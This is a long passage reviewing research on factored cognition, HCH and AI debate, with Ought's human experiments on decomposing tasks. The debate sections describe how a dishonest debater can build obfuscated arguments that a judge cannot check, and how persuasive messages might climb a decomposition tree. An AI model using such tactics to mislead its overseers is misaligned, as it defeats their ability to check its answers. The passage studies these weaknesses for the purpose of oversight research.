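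A related objection is about intuition, and its standard example is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. In Shah's version, Ramanujan immediately answered very difficult problems that people gave him. He explained that he asked himself what the answer should be, saw that it should be a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one. It is hard to see how anyone would split that into sub-questions.

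Harth replied that intuition isn't a separate kind of thinking. He argued that people can't observe what their brain does when they multiply 8 by 5 or catch a ball, but they speak of intuition only when they can't explain the result afterwards. He calls such single mental steps "primitives", and every worker in a tree depends on them.

This makes Ramanujan less mysterious, but Harth recognises that it doesn't remove the objection. A tree can combine the primitives its workers already have. New ones usually come from long practice, and a worker whose job ends after an hour has no time for that. Developers could model the workers on an expert, but then the tree would start with the expert's skills and could not add much to them. Harth thinks a debate judge is in a better position, because following an argument takes a limited set of skills. Shah's point about size also applies here, since a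 very large search might find the same continued fraction even if the tree doesn't think as Ramanujan did.

Another reader of Harth's posts raised the problem of knowledge that comes to mind only when something prompts it. Programmers get by with the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac. The rule has exceptions, but programmers remember the ones about file paths when they see a file path, and others when they see code for menus and buttons. The reader compared this to sitting silently in a meeting until a colleague suggests something you tried last week without success. In factored cognition, you would have presented your report and left before the colleague spoke.

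Harth took this seriously but thought the problem might be solvable, and the reader agreed that factored cognition might still work. Strong HCH would help a little, since a later worker could go back to the person who left, but the later worker would first have to suspect there was something to ask. A tree could also have many workers look for what might go wrong with every new proposal, though this would use a lot of the budget. It would probably work for widely shared knowledge, such as the rules about file paths, but much less well for something one worker learned in one workspace.

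### Whether people split real problems well

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that ordinary working life had already refuted the hypothesis. He called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and wondered why anyone would expect it to do better than a finite one. He presented the post as a deliberately one-sided rant and said his considered opinions were usually kinder, but the argument is serious.

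Wentworth drew his evidence from common business problems. For example, a business owner who doesn't know the law hires a lawyer, who doesn't fully know what she wants from the contract. He expected the two of them to write a worse contract than an owner who is also a contract expert. He had seen the same thing with product designers who couldn't program. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, and he didn't think they had found a general solution.

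Wentworth accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide some problems well. But anyone who relies on factored cognition to align AI has to divide that problem and its sub-problems at every level, and one piece that people can't divide could ruin the result. An engineer who agreed with him described design teams of ten whose members had to keep explaining things to one another. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was a different algorithm, which was hard to see unless one person knew about both. The engineer was sure the project would collapse if 100 people, each spending a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

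Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, questioned whether human institutions are a good guide. Economists explain most of the inefficiency in firms and markets by assuming that people have different interests. If everyone in those models wanted the same thing, as copies of one person presumably would, nearly all the inefficiency would disappear. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal but still had plenty of coordination problems. He thought much of the trouble comes from a lack of information, because people can't easily tell what others need or whose work produced a result.

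One commenter supported this with the story of a shared house early in the pandemic, where the housemates spent hours every week negotiating what each of them was allowed to do. Then they began charging one dollar per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching COVID. They already trusted each other's honesty, but the charge still eliminated most of the negotiation because each person could now see how much risk an outing posed to the others.

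Wentworth also worried about which messages would reach the top of the tree. Suppose a worker far down ignores her task and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is persuasive, each worker above her passes it on, whether or not it is true. An exponentially large tree would produce many such messages, and the ones people find hardest to ignore would reach the top. This could happen even if all the workers were doing their honest best. Since the problem gets worse as the tree grows, it weakens Shah's argument from size.

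In the same discussion, Shah pointed to other differences between AI systems and offices. Developers could train the basic model just to do its task, without a person's other desires. They could also work out an elaborate protocol once and give it to every copy, whereas an organisation has to teach its procedures to each employee. Wentworth accepted the point about protocols, but said if the case depended on it, testing protocols on people should be a high priority. He didn't accept the argument about size, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

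His examples are good evidence that people don't split problems well just because someone asks them to. They are weaker evidence about whether to use a tree, because each compares divided work with the work of one person who knows everything relevant, and supporters of factored cognition want to use it where no such person exists. Another reader cited semiconductor factories and the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code, as huge systems that people have built from parts they understand. This reader thought factored cognition could work, and was more worried that equally powerful systems nobody understands might be much easier to build. But the engineers who build chips and kernels share far more context than workers in isolated workspaces.

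### Training on the answers alone

A reader asked Stuhlmüller why anyone would decompose questions if the training uses only top-level answers, and thought the plan might be circular. Developers want to teach a model to reason well and find this hard to do with questions and answers alone, so they have people write down their reasoning in small steps. For some tasks, the resulting tree of steps is too large to run, so the developers train a model on questions and answers after all.

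The two sets of answers differ because the second comes from a process that people endorse. But a model can match those answers in training without learning the process, and then give quite different answers to unfamiliar questions. Stuhlmüller said that simply imitating the tree's answers is not enough. He expected that training would also need deliberate attempts to make the model fail, and tools that let the tree examine the inner workings of the model meant to replace it.

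Factored evaluation avoids the circularity because it uses the small steps only to judge answers, but someone then has to find the wrong step.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people acted as both debaters and judges, mainly on physics questions. They had found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, some debaters used an ambiguous phrase and later claimed whichever meaning suited them, so the rules now let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater who had made the statement. But then they found a tactic they couldn't stop, in which the dishonest debater gives a long argument with a few flawed steps and neither debater knows where the flaws are. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but she can say only that any particular step has a small chance of being wrong.

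Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is not prime but that nobody could factor. The dishonest debater claims it is prime. She picks a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these statements must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. If the debaters keep splitting the range, they will almost certainly end at a small range that contains no factor, and the judge will find nothing wrong.

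This trick probably wouldn't fool a judge, because the honest argument uses a standard test for prime numbers and looks completely different. But as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, every physics question they had been studying allowed an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one.

They also give a general recipe, in which the debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right, about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, and substantial enough to help her case if the judge assumes it. She argues for it and then repeats the process. After 20 rounds in defence of a wrong answer, about ten of her sub-claims will be false. She doesn't know which ones, but with that many falsehoods she can easily defend the answer.

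Honest arguments can also be long, and one mistake can ruin them. In two honest argument trees that Barnes and Christiano show, the debaters had already made about 30 statements before expanding half the tree. At the leaves, the debaters' confidence differed by at most about four percentage points (100% against 96%). To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

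If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks a single step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error, and she has to check 500 to have an even chance. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They thought the same limitation might affect iterated amplification. The theory from 2018 had been more encouraging because it proved that a judge with limited computing power could settle an enormous class of problems, but it assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

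Debaters often can't avoid this problem by writing down the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the version that another AI system could judge is quite short. The debaters then have to explore a few branches of an argument that nobody writes out, which allows obfuscation to succeed.

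### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into sub-claims, and the estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each one. Alice then chooses a sub-claim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits that sub-claim. This repeats until they reach a small claim that a person judges directly. In each round, Alice earns a reward proportional to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly. She also gets a small reward at the start that depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

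Suppose Alice gives ten sub-claims, exactly one is false, and nobody knows which. Bob says each has a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably choose a true one, for which Bob's probability is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by about 0.01. Alice knows that Bob is slightly wrong somewhere, but she can't take advantage of it.

The main theorem is that an honest prover with a suitable argument wins against any estimator, and that for every dishonest prover, some estimator wins on average with a comparable amount of computation. In a debate with *d* levels, the honest prover's expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where ρ measures how sensitive her argument is to errors. A prover who answers a share *s* of the questions correctly earns on average at most *s*/ρ^(*d*+1), plus a small error term. If the error term is small enough, she can earn more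 only by answering more questions correctly.

The "suitable argument" must meet two conditions. The first is that Alice can correctly answer every sub-question. If an AI system's answer rests only on a hunch that it can't break down, the guarantee doesn't apply.

The second is stability. If each sub-answer has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion's chance of being wrong must be at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of deciding whether a drug works by going with the majority of studies, when two-thirds are favourable. To overturn the result, one-sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4.

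Long proofs do badly by this standard. If a claim depends on two sub-claims that must both be true, ρ is 2. After ten levels of such splits, ρ^10 is 1,024, which is also the number of final steps. The protocol then has no clear advantage over checking every step, which the tree was supposed to avoid.

"Comparable" is also a generous description of Bob's computation. His effort includes a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so the theorem is useful only if Alice splits her claims into very few parts. Her guaranteed reward would also be a weak training signal. With ρ = 4 and five levels, it is 1/4,096, on a scale where the final human judgement can be worth up to 1.

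When the result appeared, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's view much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Anyone can defeat them by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but this also throws out honest ones, and she didn't think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol rejects true claims when the available arguments for them are unstable, and consider this erring on the side of safety. Their July 2026 version also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, caused by a mistaken definition of stability.

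### Theory from 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of stable problems with simpler rules. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob either picks one to pursue or shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says two-thirds do. If she is lying about the majority, at least a quarter of the papers she relies on must be bad, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of finding one with a single random pick and about a 94% chance with ten. If she says 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one bad paper is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50, but the rules let him object to the argument instead. With three levels of 99 sub-claims each, there are 970,299 final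 claims, but if ρ is 4 at each level, the number of attempts Bob needs grows with 4³, or 64.

Honesty is now the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. The guarantee also holds for every question, whereas in the 2025 protocol it held only on average. But Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts but no information about how they reach them. All previous theory on debate has made this assumption. Progress on long, fragile arguments will therefore require some knowledge of the structure of human judgement.

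*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how many bits of the debate transcript the judge has to inspect, and finds that very few are enough. If so, the judge's reading time is less of an obstacle than the debaters' difficulty in finding the right thing to show her.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) formalize the gap between a good argument existing and somebody finding it. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the debaters know how the judge decides. In this paper's model, the debaters have to learn this from one verdict per question, without seeing the true answers. In some of the paper's problems, opposing debaters can never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

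Lechner and colleagues also consider a judge who is sometimes wrong. For some problems, cooperating debaters can learn with *d* mistakes when every verdict is right, but any learner makes on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes when *k* verdicts are wrong. With *d* = 20 and *k* = 50, that is around 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers, 50 wrong answers would add about 50 mistakes plus a smaller term. They chose these problems to prove a worst case, and the effect may be much milder in practical ones. But human judges do make mistakes, and Harth's debate hypothesis assumes a judge who can verify every leaf.

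## Experiments in which strangers each did one small part

Harth expected workers to lose too much understanding whenever one wrote something down for another. Ought began testing this in autumn 2018 with two sets of experiments. In one, programmers took turns at the same problem, and in the other, people split questions into sub-questions and answered them in separate workspaces. Ought (2018) called both exploratory because it was still learning how to run experiments that could provide evidence for or against factored cognition.

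### Programming in ten-minute turns

Buck Shlegeris came up with the programming relay and published it as a game in 2017. In his version, the first player receives a hard problem by email and has ten minutes to write the email that the second player will receive. This continues until someone solves the problem. He suggested keeping a list of tasks at the top of the email. A player who sees three possible approaches could ask the next three players to investigate one each, and ask a fourth to read their summaries and choose. He guessed that ten-minute turns would less than double the time he needed to build the visible part of a web application, where the next step is usually obvious. But he doubted that any number of copies of himself could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French this way without translation tools.

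Ben Goldhaber built the software and ran the relay from September to November 2018. Players shared a document for notes and an editor for code. The first player started with only the problem. After ten minutes, a new player took over, having seen none of the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually need both an insight and a program. One of the simpler ones asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. For 5, there are six ways. The website checks the answers, so nobody had to judge whether a relay had succeeded. Unlike workers in a decomposition tree, the players could all read the whole problem, and nothing forced them to divide it.

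Goldhaber and Evans (2020) report that 103 programmers volunteered and began 40 problems. They worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. Ought had earlier counted 98 users, 47 hours and 281 turns, or about seven turns per problem.

Players spent 48 hours on 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes each. This average understates how long the relay would need to solve a problem, because players left 36 of the 40 unsolved, and for those it counts only the time until they stopped. It therefore can't be compared directly with the 20 to 90 minutes that Goldhaber and Evans thought one of their players would need to solve a problem alone. Dividing all 48 hours by the four solutions gives 12 hours per solution, but that overstates the time needed because it includes work on problems that people had barely started.

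Neither figure comes from a controlled comparison, since nobody gave the same problems to similar players working alone. Some volunteers couldn't have solved these problems under any conditions, so it is hard to tell which failures the ten-minute limit caused. Most players also worked on only a few problems, and Ought found that people tended to need several turns to learn to make a small contribution that helped the next player, instead of rushing towards the answer. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than ordinary work on such problems.

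Results varied a lot between problems. One relay solved a problem called Prize Strings in three turns, which took half an hour at most. On another problem, 13 attempts led to an answer that was off by only 0.00000001, but the problem still counted as unsolved.

The longest chain had 41 players, whose turns add up to nearly seven hours. They probably failed because of one faulty line of code, which was still there when the last player finished. Their problem, Pandigital Step Numbers, is about numbers that contain all ten digits and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. The program kept a yes-or-no flag for each digit to record which ones a number had used so far, but the faulty line set the flag for the number's first digit to "no". The program would have rejected 9876543210, the smallest number that qualifies, because it had not registered the 9.

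A test on ten-digit numbers would have exposed the fault in the program, because exactly one of them qualifies and the program would have found none. But each player had only ten minutes to read the notes, understand a fairly complicated program and add something useful, which left little time to doubt the work of strangers. One habit Ought found helpful was writing tests for each part of a solution, so that later players could check it without working through it again.

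Players also learned to add labels in square brackets or strike passages out, so that newcomers could see which notes to ignore. They restated problems more simply and kept lists that separated tasks someone could start immediately from those that were still too vague. In at least one document, they wrote down the strategy of using some turns just to organise the information.

On other problems, newcomers found ten pages of earlier attempts and no clear next step. One player reported that reading everything sometimes took all ten minutes. They made the most progress when someone had left a definite task. For a problem about prime numbers, the task was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Factored cognition needs most of its steps to be self-contained like this. Players couldn't always arrange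 that, because some tasks, such as finding a bug, often require understanding both the problem and the program.

Goldhaber similarly came to think that, in planning, people should decide what each part of a strategy will produce before they decide how anyone will do it. This makes the task clearer for the person who gets it and the result easier to combine with others.

### Mosaic and the switch to judging answers

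Mosaic, Ought's web application for decomposition trees, enforced the isolation that the relay lacked. In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In total, they spent about 50 hours splitting up questions and discussing how to do it better. In all but one session, the questions were reading comprehension exercises from the SAT, the American college entrance test. Participants generally had 90 seconds in each workspace.

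A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, or at least six times as long. The groups had time to finish only a few of the questions they tried. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. It tentatively described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", but said the sessions had probably not reached the hard core of the problem.

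Much of what Ought learned was about the set-up. The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought began to favour limits on text, such as 400 characters in and out of each workspace. It had planned for a human manager to assign people to questions, but this was so difficult that a program took over. Participants also needed shared habits, for example on whether to use all the time they had for a sub-question or give some back.

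To save time, Ought introduced "oracles", people with full background information and no limits, who directly answered the sub-questions that other participants could obviously have split up. The others could then concentrate on the parts where decomposition might fail. This is sensible, but any success depends on the oracles being right about which parts were easy.

In March 2019, Ought switched from asking participants to produce answers by decomposition to asking them to judge answers, a method it called factored evaluation. Building answers from small steps had required extremely large trees for any interesting task, and judging an answer is often easier than producing one. There is also no need to reconstruct a good answer from the work of non-experts if an expert can already write it. Ought also saw an advantage for training models. A judgement about which of two answers is better can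 serve directly as a reward, whereas a record of how people split up a task gives a model something to imitate but doesn't specify how bad each departure from it would be.

In the new experiments, a judge received a question about a music review from the website Pitchfork, such as what the reviewer thought of the album. She could read at most 650 characters, far less than the whole review. Two experts who had read the review each gave an answer, but one was trying to trick her. She could ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question got two competing answers, and a new judge under the same limits decided between them. This continued until a judge could choose without asking anything. Nobody could lie about what the review said or where a quotation appeared in it.

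In his talk that June, Stuhlmüller gave an example from an article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan during the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from wood pulp and ice. One expert answers that the plan would have failed because of fundamental problems, and the other that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. Both answers sound plausible to someone who hasn't read the article.

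The judge asks for the best argument on one side, and learns that the television programme *MythBusters* showed that people can build a boat from this material. Another judge checks how strong that argument is by asking whether the presenters doubted that the material would work at full scale. Now the experts can quote the article. One offers a passage about the material being bulletproof, and the other offers a passage in which the presenters built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. The last judge can easily see which passage answers the question, and the result goes back up the tree.

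Stuhlmüller said it had taken about six months to arrive at this design. He hoped to have relatively conclusive evidence within about a year, at least for limited sets of questions. He explained that the dishonest experts won if they fooled the judge. The honest ones were only told to be accurate and helpful, and for the time being Ought relied on them to do so.

By October, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. It had expected good strategies to emerge as participants tried to win, but many of the strategies they found suited only Pitchfork reviews and the rules of this game. One of the more general strategies was to split both answers into separate claims and ask the experts for evidence on each. Another was to always ask the experts what procedure to use for choosing between the answers, and then follow it. Ought thought both were promising but neither was sufficient alone.

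Judges also made avoidable mistakes, so Ought planned to give the same subtask to several people and combine their decisions. Some trees were still far too large, including the one left unfinished after two months. Ought's solution was to have the experts agree on one path through the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else. It also decided that its own staff should develop the strategies and test them on shallow trees before trying larger ones.

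### Claims about film reviews

In January 2020, Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which reports such a test in detail. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. Either way, the expert then built an argument, called a claim tree, in support of the claim.

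At depth 0, the tree is just the claim. At depth 1, quotations from the review support the claim directly. At depth 2, the quotations support several sub-claims, which support the main claim. A different expert who had also read the review added rebuttal quotes, which are passages that might undermine a step, for example by showing that a supporting quotation was misleading out of context.

The judges never saw the review. One judge might see a single sub-claim, with the quotations for and against it, and estimate as a percentage how likely the sub-claim was to be true. Another would see the main claim and the sub-claims, and estimate how likely the main claim was to be true if all the sub-claims were.

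At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their judgments by taking a percentile of their estimates. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%. A step passes if the chosen percentile is above a threshold, and the method accepts the main claim only if every step passes.

This rule suits an argument that needs all its steps, but as arguments grow, even a small error rate leads judges to reject many sound ones. Suppose judges pass a sound step 95% of the time, and their errors on different steps are independent. A sound argument with four steps then passes about 81% of the time, but one with 100 steps passes only about 0.6% of the time. For the longer argument to pass 90% of the time, judges would have to pass each sound step about 99.9% of the time.

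Ought analysed 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, and collected 2,722 judgments. The depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average. The results are given as precision (the share of accepted claims that were true), recall (the share of true claims that the method accepted), and accuracy (the share of all claims it got right). Ought cared most about precision, because it mainly wanted to avoid accepting false claims.

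Ought chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data. For the first three rows below, it picked the combination that gave the highest recall at each depth while keeping precision above 80%. The last three rows show other settings for the same depth-2 trees.

| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 82% | 36% | 65% |
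| 2 | 1st | 23% | 91% | 42% | 69% |
| 2 | 1st | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 2 | 25th | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| 2 | 50th | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

The perfect precision at depth 0 shows the risk of choosing settings after the experiment. These judges saw no evidence, and the method accepted only two claims, which happened to be true. The 55% accuracy is also little better than the 51% that someone would get by calling every claim false.

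At depth 2, the best setting accepted ten true claims and one false one, and rejected 14 true claims. At depth 1, it accepted nine true claims and two false ones. Ought acknowledged that these results don't show a significant difference between the two depths. Some depth-2 judges could also read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 at depth 1, although part of the extra text was standard wording without new information.

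The choice of setting made more difference than the second level of the tree. The 1st percentile is close to the lowest estimate any judge gave. Each depth-2 tree received an average of about 32 judgments, so one very sceptical judge could be enough to reject the whole argument. Using the 1st percentile is a good way to keep out false claims, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, four in ten accepted claims were false.

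The published figures have some small inconsistencies. Ought says it analyzed only 49 trees, but the results add up to 51 trees at depth 0, 51 at depth 1, and 49 at depth 2. At the 50% threshold, Ought reports nine false positives (false claims that the method accepted), but its percentages correspond to eight. It also reports an average of 18.86 judgments per claim at depth 0, but 826 judgments on 49 claims is 16.86. These errors don't change the overall result, though with so few trees, the result for one tree changes the accuracy by two percentage points.

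The scores of the weakest steps are better evidence that the judges noticed real flaws. When steps were scored at the 25th percentile, nine of the 25 trees for false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one of the 24 trees for true claims. So judges could find a bad step in some false arguments, but in most of them no step scored that low. Judges also disagreed widely about the same steps, and their average estimates were mostly above 50% even when the claim was false.

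### How a true quotation misled the judges

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties, but a judge who sees only these phrases could easily take "kids" and "brats" literally. Ought described such claims as more than 60% likely to be true given only the quotation, but less than 10% likely given the whole review.

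Other parts of the review make it clear that the activists are older. One of them, for example, is a college graduate. But a rebuttal could quote only about 200 characters, and the relevant details may be scattered across a review of 5,000 characters. A judge who says 60% is therefore being reasonable given what she can see. With a threshold of 50%, the step passes, and if the other steps also pass, the method accepts a false claim even though no judge reasoned badly.

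Here the opposing expert could know exactly what was wrong but have no way to show it within the rules, unlike in an obfuscated argument, where neither side knows where the flaw is.

The same thing happened with a claim about a film that China had banned. The sub-claims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. From these, the expert concluded that the reviewer was glad that the film's political statement was spreading. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges overlooked the gap in the argument, and the rebutting expert couldn't point it out because no quotation from the review would show that evidence was missing.

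Ought suggested letting experts write rebuttals in their own words, with evidence and further rebuttals attached. This would have helped in both cases but made the trees larger.

Some true claims failed because the evidence was indirect. In one review, a paragraph describes the many small cruelties that a film's heroine endures. The paragraph as a whole is positive about the film, but no single sentence conveys much about its quality, so an expert can't prove the point with short quotations. However, mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and chose the evidence were an important cause in eight of the 12 cases where the method rejected a true claim at the 50% threshold.

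Ought reported other weaknesses. Its own employees, who knew the purpose of the experiment, wrote the claims and built the trees, and they were told to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. The judges' instructions changed slightly during the experiment. Many judges also worked on several steps of the same tree, which could have given them context they weren't supposed to have. Ought avoided this where it could, and threw out a judgment if the judge reported being influenced. It thought future experiments might begin with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

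### Articles written by crowds

Crowdsourcing researchers had already had some success dividing writing among strangers. In 2011, a team at Carnegie Mellon University reported an experiment in which workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, produced five encyclopedia articles about New York City. For each article, one worker wrote an outline, several others each found one fact for a section, and others turned the facts into paragraphs. Software then combined the paragraphs. An article took 36 tasks on average and cost $3.26, or about nine cents per task.

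Unlike the relay, this experiment compared the group's work with that of people working alone. The team paid eight people $3.05 each to write a whole article, and had 15 other workers rate each article on a five-point scale. The group articles averaged 4.01 and the individual ones 3.75, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The Simple English Wikipedia article on New York got 3.95. The group articles varied less in quality and were longer, at 658 words against 393. The solo writers had agreed to write an encyclopedia article for about $3, so the result doesn't show that a group would beat a well-paid writer.

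In another test, the team had workers research cars for a suburban family. One listed criteria such as safety, another listed models, and others found facts for each cell of the resulting table and summarised them. This took 54 tasks and cost $3.70. The team couldn't get anyone to make such a table alone, even for more money. So one advantage of splitting up work on such a marketplace is that people will accept small parts of a job they would refuse to do whole.

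Turning a research paper into a news story was more difficult. The paper, published in *Science*, was about how social influence affects which songs become popular in an artificial music market. With help from two journalists, the team split the job into 31 subtasks, and workers made 262 contributions for a total of about $100. Four raters scored the opening paragraphs between 1.25 and 6.25 out of 7. A professional journalist was impressed that seven of the ten openings then available included the main news, that social influence helps determine success.

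But none of the openings or descriptions of the research mentioned another important finding, that it was very hard to predict which songs would become popular. The paper's first author said that many professional reporters had missed this too, so the division of work may not have caused the omission.

Bad early decisions caused damage in these experiments too. One of the New York articles suffered because all the later tasks depended on a poor outline. To see whether workers could prevent this, the team collected 20 outlines for a different article and asked other workers to each combine three of them into a better one. Raters comparing an original outline with a combined one preferred the combined one 61% of the time.

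A later Carnegie Mellon system kept even more of the overall picture from its workers. *The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016) criticises earlier approaches to interdependent work, including Wikipedia, for relying on a few people to keep track of the whole. In its system, each person sees only a part, and a computer helps combine their contributions into a larger view. A machine-learning program sorts and organises the information, according to the university's announcement, *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016). Workers earned $1 for five to ten minutes of work. Other crowd workers found the resulting articles more useful than pages from the top five Google results, but this does not show that the articles were accurate.

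In all these systems, the researchers worked out the main stages in advance. The workers chose headings and facts, but they didn't have to discover that an article needs an outline, evidence and paragraphs. The experiments therefore show that strangers can carry out a familiar method in small pieces, but not whether they could find a method for a problem nobody knows how to divide, which is what Harth doubted.

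Fiction is harder to split up, even when people know roughly how to write it, because changing one scene can require changes throughout the plot. In another crowdsourcing experiment, workers alternated between choosing a goal for the story and dividing that goal into small revisions. Their stories were better than those by workers who took turns improving a draft. Choosing a goal presumably required some of them to think about the story as a whole, which workers in isolated workspaces couldn't do.

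### From people to machines

Evans (2020) wrote in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* that Ought ran its experiments to learn whether iterated amplification, debate and related methods were viable. How much evidence the results provide on that question depends on what caused each success or failure.

Some failures would affect people and machines alike. A model shown only the phrases about rich kids and slumming brats has no more evidence than a human judge, and even a perfect reader would probably think that the activists were at school. The remedy is to show the judge more text or let the other expert explain the problem, because a more intelligent judge would still lack that information.

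Most relay players were inexperienced, with only a few chances to learn how to leave good notes. A developer could train a model on thousands of hand-overs, and every copy of the model would then follow the same protocol, as Shah had pointed out.

When copies of one model act as judges, though, they may all misread a passage in the same way, and combining their judgments won't remove that error. The human judges disagreed so much that Ought had difficulty choosing a setting, but one sceptic could sometimes stop a false claim that the others believed.

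Machines can take over steps that follow fixed rules. In 2018, Ought's engineer Derek Elkins built Affable, a successor to *Patchwork* that turns recorded human actions into program code. He used it to evaluate two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a very simple programming language, by asking and answering questions. The program could then use his recorded actions to evaluate every other expression in the language without human help. This puts Stuhlmüller's universality argument into practice but has the same limitation, because Elkins already knew the rules, while the relay players and the film judges had none to follow.

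The experiments also provide little evidence about large trees. The longest relay had 41 turns and the film arguments had at most five steps, while iterated amplification is supposed to approximate trees with vast numbers of workers. Ought wanted to show that accuracy improves with depth. It hoped that a depth-5 tree would eventually handle many more claims than a depth-2 tree, and that the method would work for whole collections of books. Steady improvement over several levels would have been some reason to expect more from larger trees, but the results at depths 1 and 2 were too close to establish even the start of a trend. Wei Dai later commented on Evans's post that the experiments did not seem very conclusive, and asked whether there had been any updates, since he couldn't find one.

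Human opponents may also be too easy to beat. In the Mosaic experiments, people tried to mislead the judges with tricks they thought of themselves, but an AI system trained for a long time to win might find much better ones. Even if the judges had reliably chosen the honest answers, developers would have needed to test the method again with stronger opponents. The honest experts could improve too, and a more capable one might find a short quotation that settles a question on which a person would have lost. But if the details are scattered through a long review, there may be no such quotation.

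## Experiments in which people divided up their own work

The strangers in Ought's experiments each worked on one piece of a task without knowing its background. A person who divides up her own work also works in pieces, but she knows what the job is for, remembers the earlier steps and can change how she split it. Experiments on such people are weak evidence about isolated workers, but they show whether splitting helps someone who loses no context by it.

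### Sums, sorting and transcription

In *Break It Down* (2015), Cheng, Teevan and colleagues paid 110 online workers $3 each to do one type of task, both whole and in pieces. Forty-two people added up ten prices on a receipt, either all together or one line at a time with a running total. Another 28 sorted seven lines of numbers by how many odd numbers each line contained. In the divided version, they compared two lines at a time, and a program chose each pair. The other 40 typed out about 30 seconds of an audiobook, either as one clip or as five clips cut at natural pauses.

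The divided versions took longer overall, but people made fewer mistakes in all three tasks. The paper says dividing uninterrupted arithmetic added about 42 seconds, though its own statistical model implies about 19. In that model, the share of wrong totals falls from about 10% to about 5%. People spent some of the extra time typing a running total after every line. Cheng and colleagues think typing the totals may also explain the better results, because people had less to do in their heads.

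Transcription didn't take significantly longer when the work was split into pieces. People given the whole clip paused and restarted it as they went, so they were already partly dividing the work themselves.

On average, 77% of participants preferred the pieces, and they rated the mental workload 6% to 9% lower. Dividing a task may also make interruptions less disruptive. In some rounds the program stopped people eight times, roughly every ten seconds, and made them add two numbers before they could continue. This slowed people down on the undivided arithmetic task but barely changed times for the divided tasks. However, the evidence across all three tasks was weak (p = 0.10), and interruptions had no clear effect on mistakes, whether or not the task was divided.

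Giving one person many similar pieces also has some benefit. In *Chain Reactions* (Cai, Iqbal and Teevan, 2016), people did simple writing tasks faster when the previous task was of the same type. A system that gives every piece to a new worker would presumably lose this advantage.

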